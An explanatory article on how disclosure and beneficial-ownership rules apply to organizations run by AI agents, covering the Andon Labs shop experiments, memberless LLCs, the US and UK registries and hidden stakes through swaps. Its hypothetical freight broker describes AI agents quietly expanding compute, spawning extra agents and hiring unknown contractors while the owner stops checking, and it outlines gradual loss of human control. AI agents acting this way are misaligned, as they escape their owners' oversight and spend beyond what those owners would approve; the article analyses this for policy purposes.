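# Mandatory disclosure rules for organizations run by AI

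## What an AI-run organization is and how disclosure rules work

Mandatory disclosure rules are laws that require people or organizations to report specific facts to a regulator or the public. Governments use them to learn who owns companies, who trades which securities, who works for foreign powers and, more recently, who trains large AI models. Legislatures wrote most of these rules assuming that humans run the organizations that file. That assumption weakened in 2025 and 2026, as companies began to let AI agents run small businesses and a draft bill in Delaware would let an agent serve as a company's legal manager. AI agents are AI systems that use tools, accounts or money to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. No single law governs what a business run by an agent must report. Regulators have a mix of older reporting rules on ownership, trading and foreign influence, and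 newer ones on computing, electricity and AI systems themselves.

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make or carry out most daily operating decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge and whom to pay, regardless of which humans are officially in charge. A firm can therefore be AI-run even if it has two hundred warehouse workers, and a firm with no employees may not be AI-run if its owner still picks every supplier.

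Drift is a gradual loss of human direction, in which an organization's conduct stops following what the humans responsible for it want or would approve. No owner reviews everything, so the test is whether she would approve if she knew the facts.

Drift differs from fraud, where a human wants the conduct and hides it. A money launderer who puts a front man's name on the forms still controls the company. In a drifted company, everyone named on the forms may be honest and may not have intended the result. Drift also differs from ordinary automation. Payroll software pays thousands of people without anyone approving each payment, but the employer still gets exactly what it asked for, so an organization can be almost wholly automated without having drifted.

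### Businesses that AI agents already run

The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 they put a Claude-based agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" for the vending business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius researched suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. Humans stocked the shelves and made the payments for purchases, so Claudius had to check with a person before each one.

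The human overseers also had to step in. Claudius and a second agent, acting as its chief executive, were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Another time, staff confused a vote on the chief executive agent's name so badly that Claudius announced that a human employee had been elected head of the business, and the overseers had to take back control. The chief executive agent was a poor supervisor and did not replace human direction. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic noted that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

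In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the products and prices, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported, and interviewed and hired staff. The shop's website gave Luna the title "Owner" and called Andon Market the city's first "AI-owned boutique". But Andon Labs had signed the lease, as Blooloop's *Andon Market* noted, and formally employed the two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). The employment records would therefore show an ordinary startup with two shop workers.

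Luna's best-known decision came in August, when it moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. A forgotten lateness policy is a trivial matter, but it shows how a business can stop following a written rule without anyone deciding to drop it.

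The third case is a Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini model, with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers, while humans prepared and served the food. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves and on canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By November most days still brought fewer than ten purchases, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

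These are small, staged experiments whose organizers watch them closely and want people to know about them. They are good evidence of how much an agent can control, but weak evidence of how often such businesses drift, since an AI-run company outside an experiment has no particular reason to publish its mistakes.

### Why the law still finds a human

Software has no legal standing in these arrangements, so a person or a company holds each lease, permit and bank account, and the law treats the agent's actions as the holder's own. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that US law requires the managers of corporations to be humans but lets other legal persons, such as companies, manage noncorporate firms. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the laws that Idaho and Utah have passed against AI personhood.

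Ownership rules also assume that a human ultimately owns or controls each legal entity. That human is called the beneficial owner, and under the international standard that LoPucki discusses in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), only a human can be one. A form based on this definition has a field for a person's name but no field for reporting that an AI makes the decisions.

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, may change this. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated June 2, would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" within a supervised test program. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) reported in November that AI agents could be the legally recognized managers of such companies. Nobody had yet introduced the bill. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the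 plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They wrote in Fortune that a recognized legal identity would make an autonomous system "legible to law", with a defined target for responsibility and damages. Others are warier. On October 26, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

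Visibility would improve only partly. Quinn notes that the draft would exempt many of the records companies submit from the state's freedom of information law, so regulators would see records the public could not. A test program also covers only the businesses that join it, so an operator who wanted to stay unseen could form an ordinary company under a human's name.

### The memberless company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that US law already lets software go without the human name. The argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

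1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The fourth step is crucial because an LLC without members normally dissolves. Under the uniform act that more than twenty states base their laws on, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern (2019) interprets this rule as a default that the operating agreement can change or remove, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

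Matthew Scherer disputes this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). In Bayern's account of the objection, New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC, and courts would reject as absurd a result that no legislature had in mind. Bayern answers that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute elsewhere provides for companies without members. Virginia lets an LLC form without any. He also questions how the absurdity argument would ever reach a judge. If a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000 and the neighbors find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, it is hard to say who has been wronged, or who should get the house if the company dissolves.

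Bayern has the stronger argument about the wording of those statutes, though his claim does not hold in every state. In the Nevada Revised Statutes, *§ 86.151. Filing requirements* provides that an LLC in business "must have one or more members", with an exception elsewhere in the law. One strict state may not matter much, since US states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state that chartered it.

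He also offers ways to avoid the dispute. Two LLCs can own each other after the founder leaves both. A company can also have a thousand scattered members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay twenty in advance to vote no. The crudest method is to falsely name a member. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it.

LoPucki accepts that algorithms can lawfully control companies and regards this as a grave danger, above all because governments cannot tell which companies have no human controller. He sees the best hope for detection in requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners. An algorithmic company would then have to disclose that it had no human controller or falsely name one. Investigators could check whether the named person plausibly ran the company, and LoPucki cites evidence that front men usually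 confess when the police come. The United States later adopted a beneficial ownership disclosure requirement, then lifted it for domestic companies.

That test works less well on the most ordinary arrangement, a company with one real human owner who lets software run it. Nobody disputes that this is legal, and the filing is true. Bayern himself calls this arrangement fragile because the owner can rewrite the operating agreement at any time, but her power to take back control only helps if she notices a reason to use it.

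### Losing control without breaking a rule

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how a society might fail to notice people losing their leverage over its institutions, even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone. It argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed them: firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom could withhold their cooperation. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and those who hold back lose out to competitors. Human leverage shrinks with every replacement. Economic power gained this way can also shape laws and culture, which then offer less resistance to further replacement.

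Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making each AI system obedient is enough to keep humans in control, even if humans still own the companies, write the laws and use capable AI to supervise the rest. Owners under competitive pressure may keep delegating to AI even when they dislike the overall result. This argument is a forecast about whole societies.

In a company, a manager who gives strange orders depends on employees to carry them out, and those employees can object, resign or call a journalist. If AI agents replace them, most of that resistance disappears, along with many of the people who would have noticed that the orders no longer came from the manager. Regulators mostly look for violations such as a false entry or a missing license, and replacing employees with agents may produce none.

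### The six parts of a disclosure regime

The information a regulator can see about an AI-run company depends on how the reporting duty is designed. A disclosure regime has six parts, and the US individual income tax return illustrates all of them.

| Part | What the law has to settle | The tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What creates the duty to report | Usually, income above a set amount |
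| Filer | Who must report | The taxpayer, or a married couple jointly |
| Content | Which facts the report contains | Income, deductions, credits and tax due |
| Recipient | Who receives the report and who else may read it | The Internal Revenue Service, which must keep it confidential, with exceptions |
| Verification | How anyone checks it | Comparison with employers' and banks' reports; audits |
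| Penalty | What follows a late, missing or false report | Interest and fines; prison for some deliberate falsehoods |

A trigger based on size or a percentage is called a reporting threshold, and it gives people who would rather not file a reason to stay just under it. Disclosure rules vary most in how reports are verified. An employee who understates her wages will probably be caught, because her employer also reports them to the government. A report like this, filed by someone else about you, is called a third-party report. A plumber who takes cash faces no such check unless he is audited.

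The return also relies on a person who knows the facts. Signing under penalty of perjury deters taxpayers from lying, but it does much less to prevent errors when the signer believes every figure her software gave her. Self-reports have a poor record even when humans prepare them. If the figures are right, an audit will confirm the return, no matter who is really running the business.

### One freight broker, two conditions

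A hypothetical US freight broker illustrates the problem. It finds trucks for companies with goods to move and keeps a margin on each load. It is a Delaware corporation with a federal broker registration and no employees. One woman owns all the shares and is the only director. AI agents quote prices, sign contracts with shippers and truckers, rent cloud computing and move money through the company's bank account. Last year the company took in $40 million and spent $1.2 million on computing.

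In the well-supervised version, the director has written down what the agents may do. They cannot pay a new supplier or open an account without her approval, and she refuses often enough that her approval is a real check. Every week she picks a few contracts and reads them in full. All the computing comes from one cloud provider and is used for pricing, route planning and paperwork, and she could explain the bill to a stranger. Last spring she shut down an agent that had begun offering truckers terms she thought unfair.

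The drifted version began the same way. Approvals were slowing the business down, so she raised the payment limit, then later raised it again. The agents started sending her summaries instead of contracts, and because the summaries were accurate, she stopped opening the attachments. Her standing instruction was to keep the business growing and never leave a load uncovered. Under that instruction, the agents have spread the $1.2 million across three cloud providers, and more than half of it now pays for additional agents that do no freight work. They hire contractors she has never heard of for projects she could not describe. Each step was within the authority she had given them. She would object to much of this if she understood it, but customers are happy and the profit is the same, so nothing has prompted her to look.

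Both versions file the same paperwork. The certificate of incorporation, the broker registration and the bank's record of who controls the account all name the director. The tax returns match line by line, with $1.2 million for computing and the same total for outside contractors. The director signs the returns herself, and every figure is correct.

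## Company ownership registries and the end of US domestic reporting

Until March 2025, the freight broker's director would also have had to file a federal form that came closer than any tax return to identifying who runs her company. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress enacted on January 1, 2021 over President Trump's veto, required most US companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects financial intelligence. Congress was targeting shell companies, which exist on paper and have no operations or employees. Few US jurisdictions required companies to disclose their owners, as FinCEN noted in its reporting rule (Federal Register, 2022), so investigators who traced money to a shell company had to identify its owner by slower means.

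FinCEN has since exempted all US companies from the reporting requirement. The original requirement is still worth examining because it covered control as well as ownership.

### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, and to foreign companies registered to do business in a state. The Act exempted 23 categories, which are listed in *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Most cover banks, insurers, listed companies and others that already give ownership details to a regulator. Another category covered large operating companies, which FinCEN considered a low risk for money laundering. To qualify, a company needed a US office, at least 21 full-time employees and annual gross receipts above $5 million.

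That headcount rule produces odd results for AI-run organizations. The freight broker takes in $40 million, eight times the revenue threshold, but has no employees, so it would have had to report. A rival with the same revenue, an office and 25 dispatchers would have been exempt even if AI agents made every decision and the dispatchers only answered the phone.

Under the Act, an individual was a beneficial owner if she either owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it, whatever she owned. The *Corporate Transparency Act* applies both tests to control exercised "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise", which matters because contracts and swaps can give someone power over a company without any shares.

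FinCEN's 2022 rule treated senior officers, such as the chief executive or general counsel, as having substantial control of a company, along with anyone doing a similar job under another title. The same applied to people who could appoint or remove a senior officer or most of the board. The rule also covered anyone who directed, or had substantial influence over, important decisions, including major spending, the choice of business lines and the signing of significant contracts. A final clause covered any other form of substantial control, so that lawyers could not avoid the rule by finding arrangements the list had missed.

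The company gave each beneficial owner's name, date of birth and home address, along with an image of a passport, driver's license or similar document. It had 30 days to report any change. The company certified that the report was true, but FinCEN had no routine way to check that the people named were the real owners.

Someone who willfully lied or failed to file risked a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, a criminal fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. A company that made an honest mistake and corrected it within 90 days owed nothing. The public could not see the database. Federal agencies could search it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, while state and local police needed a court's authorization and banks needed the company's consent. An official who leaked an entry faced up to five years in prison.

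### Fifteen months of domestic reporting

Reporting began on January 1, 2024. Existing companies had a year to file, and those formed during 2024 had 90 days. Small-business groups sued, arguing that Congress had no power to demand the information. In March 2024 a federal court in Alabama ruled for one of them, but its order protected only the parties to the case. Two judges in Texas then blocked the rule for the whole country. The changing dates left company owners unsure from one week to the next whether they had to file. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* set out those dates.

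| Date | Event | Duty on US companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2024 | Reporting begins | In force |
| December 3, 2024 | A Texas court blocks the Act nationwide in *Texas Top Cop Shop* | On hold |
| January 7, 2025 | A second Texas court halts the reporting rule in *Smith* | On hold |
| January 23, 2025 | The Supreme Court pauses the first order | Still on hold under *Smith* |
| February 18, 2025 | The *Smith* court pauses its own order | In force, with a new deadline of March 21 |
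| March 2, 2025 | Treasury says it will not enforce the Act against US citizens or companies | On paper only |
| March 26, 2025 | FinCEN's interim rule exempts US companies | None |
| August 14, 2026 | The final rule takes effect | None |

The challengers won delays in court but lost their constitutional arguments. On December 16, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Act regulates economic activity and so falls within Congress's power over commerce. It also rejected the claim that the Act on its face violates the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. The ruling ended the Alabama order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025). MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges on the first day of its 2026 term.

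By then US companies had nothing to file, but the small-business group behind the Alabama case still wanted the Act struck down. It told the justices that a future administration could otherwise revive domestic reporting, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. The worry is reasonable, since the Act is still law and the exemption is only a regulation.

### The 2026 rule and who still reports

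FinCEN announced the final rule on August 11, 2026. It permanently exempts every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners, regardless of the company's size or who owns it. It also exempts US persons, so foreign companies that must file don't have to report their American owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the rule "a victory for common sense and American small businesses" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

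The duty now covers only companies formed under foreign law that have registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction, unless one of the older exemptions applies. They must report their non-US beneficial owners within 30 days of registering. A foreign company whose owners are all American still files a report about itself but lists no owners. In 2022 FinCEN had counted 32,556,929 companies that would have to report. Under the narrower rule it expected about 20,000 in the first year and roughly 5,000 new ones a year. GAO puts the first-year figure at 0.06 percent of the original number.

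FinCEN also said it would delete the information that US companies and US persons had already filed. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, FinCEN will search the database once and identify Americans by documents such as passports and driver's licenses. Data about Americans that arrives after February 10, 2027 will stay in the system.

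FinCEN's authority to remove this data is disputed. As davidlopezkurtz points out in *Shall Be Maintained*, the Act requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a company terminates. That clause protects information the Act requires, and FinCEN says it is removing data that nobody would have had to report if the final rule had applied from the start. A court would have to decide whether an exemption in 2026 can change what the law required of a company in 2024.

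Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon on October 27, 2026 to overturn both rules. They argue that FinCEN rewrote the Act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They have also asked the judge to stop FinCEN from deleting records while the case continues, though Sidley noted that it was unclear whether the deletion had already begun. If the states win, domestic reporting could return, but the database might be empty by then.

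### Burden against usefulness

Treasury's first argument for the exemption was cost. FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on their initial reports in the first year, an average of about $670 each. A company with a simple ownership structure would need around 90 minutes to read the form, gather the documents and file, while one with a complex structure would need almost eleven hours. FinCEN expected the exemption to save about $9 billion a year. It also argued that most of the companies affected are small and honest, and that banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them when they open an account.

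The Act does not allow an exemption based on cost alone. The Treasury secretary must also determine, with the written agreement of the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, that the reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement and national security agencies. All three officials agreed that this was true of domestic reports. GAO found no analysis in the interim rule to support that conclusion, and FinCEN acknowledged in the rule that it had not yet been able to measure the value of the lost information. Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* reported that Treasury defended the decision in the final rule as a "balancing test" between useful information and burden.

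Defenders of the law include prosecutors, narcotics officers and anti-corruption groups, and their evidence comes largely from criminal cases. GAO describes a money launderer linked to the Sinaloa Cartel who moved about $16.5 million in drug proceeds through shell companies formed in Wyoming. In its 2024 risk assessment, Treasury called the lack of timely ownership information the most significant gap in US defenses against money laundering. GAO adds that some transactions never pass through a bank that has to ask who owns a company, and that banks ask when a company opens an account, which may be long after its founders have left. In February 2026 FinCEN relaxed the bank rule, so banks no longer have to repeat the check for each new account unless they have reason to doubt the earlier answers or their own risk procedures call for it.

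The defenders' most damaging point is that the 2025 rule exempts companies based on where they were formed, regardless of where their owners live. Treasury kept reporting for foreign companies because it considers them riskier, but a foreigner can form a company in Delaware about as easily as an American can, and then has nothing to report. CREW (2025), a government ethics group, asked how the authorities could know, without collecting ownership information, that a domestic company was not a shell for foreign interests. A foreign company that already has to report can also avoid doing so by moving its American business into a new US subsidiary, a gap that Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* lists among the rule's problems.

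Treasury has better evidence on cost, and the registry's defenders have better evidence that shell companies do harm, but neither side has shown how much the registry helped. GAO collected cases of criminals hiding behind companies, but ownership reports did not expose the criminals in any of them. Investigators had little time to build cases using the registry, because it took domestic reports for less than fifteen months and court orders suspended the duty to report for about eleven weeks of that period.

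GAO recommended that Treasury work out how to fill the gap, and Treasury disagreed. State records can fill only part of it. Most states collect the names of a corporation's officers or directors, but these people may not own or control it, and few states ask about shareholders. Delaware does not collect the names of an LLC's members or managers. Washington, D.C., asks for the name of anyone who owns more than 10 percent of a company or controls it, and accepts another legal entity as a beneficial owner. Even that broader definition would not cover software, which is neither a person nor a legal entity.

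### New York's law

New York tried to build its own registry with the LLC Transparency Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act covers limited liability companies but not corporations. It uses the federal definition of a reporting company, including any changes made by federal regulation, so its scope narrowed when FinCEN narrowed that definition in 2025.

The legislature passed a bill in June 2025 to cut the tie, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on December 19. She wrote that more requirements for LLCs were "not in the interest of New York State", according to Mondaq's *A Holiday Present for New York LLCs*. The law therefore covers only LLCs formed under another country's laws and authorized to do business in New York, as Morgan Lewis' *Governor's Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026) explained. LLCs that registered before 2026 must file by December 31,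 2026, and those that register later must file within 30 days of registration, according to Loeb's *New York LLC Transparency Act Update* (2026).

Few companies fit that description. Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026) puts foreign LLCs at 0.04 percent of all LLCs in the United States. Lawyers at Willkie expect few filings, because almost all foreign companies that operate in the United States do so through a subsidiary formed there. The law would not cover the freight broker, both because it is a corporation and because it was formed in Delaware.

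### The British register

Since 2016 most UK companies have had to name their "people with significant control" in a register that, unlike the American one, anyone can search for free. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to similar registers in the EU in 2022. Under the British rules, a person counts if she holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control over the company. These tests are close enough to the American ones for Britain's longer record to be a fair guide to what goes wrong.

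For the register's first eight years, Companies House, the agency that keeps it, had little power to question what companies sent in and accepted any form that was complete. Kevin Brewer, a businessman who wanted to expose this weakness, registered one company in the name of Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for Companies House, and another in the name of the politician James Cleverly. In 2018 Brewer became the first person convicted of filing false information with the agency, and had to pay more than £12,000.

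For *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the anti-corruption group Global Witness searched the whole register for implausible entries. About 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old. More than 10,000 companies had named a foreign company as their owner, which the rules seldom allow, and roughly 335,000 declared that they had no person with significant control. More than 300 companies appeared to own themselves through circular structures.

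Some of these entries are probably innocent. A company with five equal shareholders may have nobody above 25 percent, and many of the owners listed as infants are probably adults who typed the wrong birth year. The circular companies are harder to explain innocently. They resemble Bayern's proposal for two companies that own each other after their founder leaves both. Global Witness could find them because the register was public and searchable, which let outsiders run checks that the agency did not.

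Parliament gave Companies House the power to query and reject filings from March 2024. Since November 18, 2025, new directors and new people with significant control have had to prove who they are, usually by matching their face to a passport or another official document, online or through an authorized firm. Existing ones had to do the same over the next year, and Companies House put the total at six to seven million people.

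These checks block Brewer's method, since he could not have passed as Vince Cable, and make invented owners much riskier to use. They do little about nominees, people named in a filing who act on someone else's instructions. A student who accepts £200 to appear as a company's owner will pass, because her passport is real and the face on it is hers. The check establishes that she exists and took part in the filing, but nobody asks her whether she controls the company.

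### The freight broker's report

If the original US rule were still in force and the freight broker had to file, its director would meet the ownership test because she holds all the shares. She would also meet the control test because she is the only director and does the job of a chief executive. She would enter her name, date of birth and home address, attach a copy of her driver's license and certify that the report is true.

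It is true in both versions of the company. In the drifted version, AI agents decide on major spending and sign significant contracts, and the 2022 rule counted those among the important decisions that reveal substantial control. But both tests cover only individuals, so an agent could make every decision on FinCEN's list and the form would need no new name. The duty to report changes would not help either, because the director keeps the same shares, job and address, and nothing on the form changes as the company drifts.

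The Act's exclusion for nominees does not keep her off the form, because it covers only those who act "on behalf of another individual". She acts for no other individual, and the law does not treat the software as one. She is also unlike the paid front men whom LoPucki expects to confess when the police arrive, since she would tell investigators that she was the real owner and could prove it.

The form would work better on a memberless LLC, for the reason LoPucki gave. FinCEN's guidance assumed that at least one individual would have substantial control of every reporting company, so a blank section would prompt questions, and willfully inventing a name is a crime. The registry might also have caught agents that set up companies. A subsidiary of the freight broker would have had to name the director as its beneficial owner, because she owns it indirectly. An investigator searching for her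 name could then have found companies she had never heard of, and would have learned this by calling her.

### A question about software

To tell the two versions apart, the form would need to ask about decisions. Asking whether the company uses AI wouldn't distinguish them, since both would answer yes, as would many ordinary businesses. Asking whether AI controls the company wouldn't work either, because the drifted director is legally in charge and believes she is in control.

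A workable disclosure question could start from FinCEN's own list of important decisions. Companies would report which kinds of these decisions software made in the past year without an individual approving each one. For each kind, they would also report who could stop or reverse such a decision, when that person last did so, and what the decision was.

The answers to the first half would be similar in both versions, because agents sign contracts and spend money in each, but the answers to the second half would differ. The well-supervised director could name a supplier she turned down this month and the agent she shut down last spring. The drifted director would have the same legal power to refuse, but she might have to go back two years for an example, and she would have none for the contractors she has never heard of.

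An old date for the last veto would not prove drift, because an owner has little to refuse when the company's agents work well within narrow limits. The question could also push directors to veto something harmless once a year so they have a date to write down. Agents could draft the answer for the owner to sign, as they already do with her summaries. The answer would be most useful where someone could check it against an outside record, such as the bank's log of a payment she says she blocked.

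## Derivatives that hid large shareholdings

The Corporate Transparency Act's wording on control by contract matches an older rule on listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted that rule in 1977 to decide which investors must reveal large stakes. Investors have since found ways to get most of the advantages of a large shareholding without owning the shares.

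### The 5 percent rule

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1968, applies to anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares. The investor must file a public form, Schedule 13D, that states her identity, the size of her stake, the source of her money, her plans for the company and any contracts she has involving its shares. Investors who don't want to influence the company can usually file a shorter form. If several investors act together, the law adds up their holdings.

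"Beneficial owner" has a broader meaning here than in the ownership registries, because it can be a fund or company as well as a human. An investor is a beneficial owner if they have the power to vote or sell the shares, either directly or through a contract or another arrangement.

Congress wanted shareholders to know when someone might be gathering enough votes to take control, so the rule applies to whoever has power over shares, regardless of who gains or loses when the price moves. In 1968 the person with the votes nearly always had the money at stake too. Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, made it easy to separate the two.

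### How a total return swap works

Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $50 each, and an investor wants the gains and losses on 10 percent of them. She could buy 10 million shares for $500 million. Instead, she could sign a total return swap with a bank, under which the bank pays her any rise in the value of 10 million shares, plus the dividends. In return, she pays the bank any fall in their value, plus interest on $500 million. The table shows the result after one year, with interest at 5 percent and a dividend of $1 a share.

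| | Share price rises to $60 | Share price falls to $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | Bank pays $100 million | Investor pays $100 million |
| Dividends | Bank pays $10 million | Bank pays $10 million |
| Interest | Investor pays $25 million | Investor pays $25 million |
| Investor's result | Gain of $85 million | Loss of $115 million |

She would have had the same results if she had borrowed $500 million at 5 percent and bought the shares. The bank earns its money from the interest and does not want to bet on the share price, so it usually buys 10 million shares itself. Any rise in their value then covers what it owes her.

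The bank is now the shareholder and holds the votes. If the swap is cash-settled, it ends with a payment, and the investor never has a right to the shares. A single bank that bought all 10 million shares would have to report a 10 percent stake, but the investor can divide the swap equally among three banks. Each bank then holds about 3.3 percent, and neither the banks nor the investor has to report.

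*The New Vote Buying* (2006), by the law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black, calls this "hidden ownership". It also calls it "morphable", because the investor can often turn it into votes when she needs them. She can end the swap and buy the shares from the bank, which no longer wants them, or she can hope that the bank votes as she would like in order to keep her business.

### CSX and the Children's Investment Fund

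The Children's Investment Fund, or TCI, a London hedge fund, used this arrangement to build a position in CSX, one of the largest US railroads. TCI thought new policies, and new managers if necessary, would raise CSX's share price. According to the Southern District of New York's trial ruling, *CSX Corporation v. The Children’s Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (2008), TCI signed its first swaps in October 2006. By mid-February 2007 it had the gains and losses on 13.6 percent of CSX without owning any shares.

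TCI spread the swaps over eight banks so that none of them would hold more than 5 percent. TCI's finance chief had told the fund's board that swaps offered "the ability to purchase without disclosure to the market or the company". TCI approached CSX's managers within weeks and later told them that it "owned" 14 percent. Other shareholders learned of TCI's interest only in April 2007, when CSX mentioned a "significant economic position" in a quarterly report without giving its size. TCI and another hedge fund, 3G Capital, filed a Schedule 13D in December 2007, fourteen months after the first swap. They then sought five of the twelve seats on CSX's board.

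As that contest approached, TCI moved swaps covering about 9 percent of CSX from six other banks to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup. Its founder, Christopher Hohn, acknowledged discussing whether the choice of banks would help in a vote, partly because a hedge fund inside Deutsche Bank also had a position in CSX. No contract gave TCI control of these banks' votes, but Judge Lewis Kaplan observed that banks seeking swap business understand that activist clients prefer banks that vote their way.

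CSX sued, and SEC staff told the court that a swap did not make an investor like TCI a beneficial owner if the bank bought and voted its shares for its own reasons. Hu and Black took opposite sides in letters to the SEC. Black argued that investors may choose swaps precisely because they don't have to disclose them, while Hu and two colleagues wrote that TCI's conduct had undermined the integrity of the market.

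Kaplan found persuasive arguments that TCI owned the banks' shares in the legal sense, but he did not decide the point. He relied instead on an anti-evasion rule, which treats an investor as a beneficial owner if she uses a contract to avoid becoming one as part of a plan to escape reporting. TCI's own emails about keeping each bank under 5 percent helped prove the plan. The judge ordered the funds not to break the rule again, but under precedent he could not stop them from voting their shares. According to McDermott's *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI* (2011), the funds ran a successful slate of candidates for the board.

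The appeal took three years, and in *CSX Corp. v. The Children’s Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), the Second Circuit's judges disagreed about swaps and declined to rule on them. They canceled Kaplan's order and asked him to decide whether TCI and 3G had formed a group to buy the shares they owned outright, which together had passed 5 percent by April 2007.

Judge Ralph Winter wrote separately that a swap gives an investor no control unless she has an agreement with the bank about its votes or shares. If managers refuse to change course, she has to end her swaps and buy shares at the market price, paying for both the swaps and the shares. Winter is right that swaps are an expensive way to win a board seat, but TCI chose its banks carefully, which suggests that it hoped to get more from them than a payment.

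The secrecy had few consequences for TCI. Both courts let it vote its shares, and neither ordered it to compensate anyone. The people most likely to have been harmed were shareholders who sold in late 2006 and early 2007 without knowing that a large buyer was waiting. TCI admitted it had wanted to avoid the higher price that disclosure would have caused.

### Schaeffler and Porsche

In July 2008 Schaeffler, a family-owned German maker of bearings, announced a bid for Continental, a tire and car-parts company with about three times its sales. Schaeffler had already secured access to about 36 percent of Continental. It owned just under the 3 percent of shares at which German law required a report, and had rights to acquire about 5 percent more. Cash-settled swaps arranged by Merrill Lynch covered another 28 percent. Continental's managers and shareholders learned of the full position from the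 bid.

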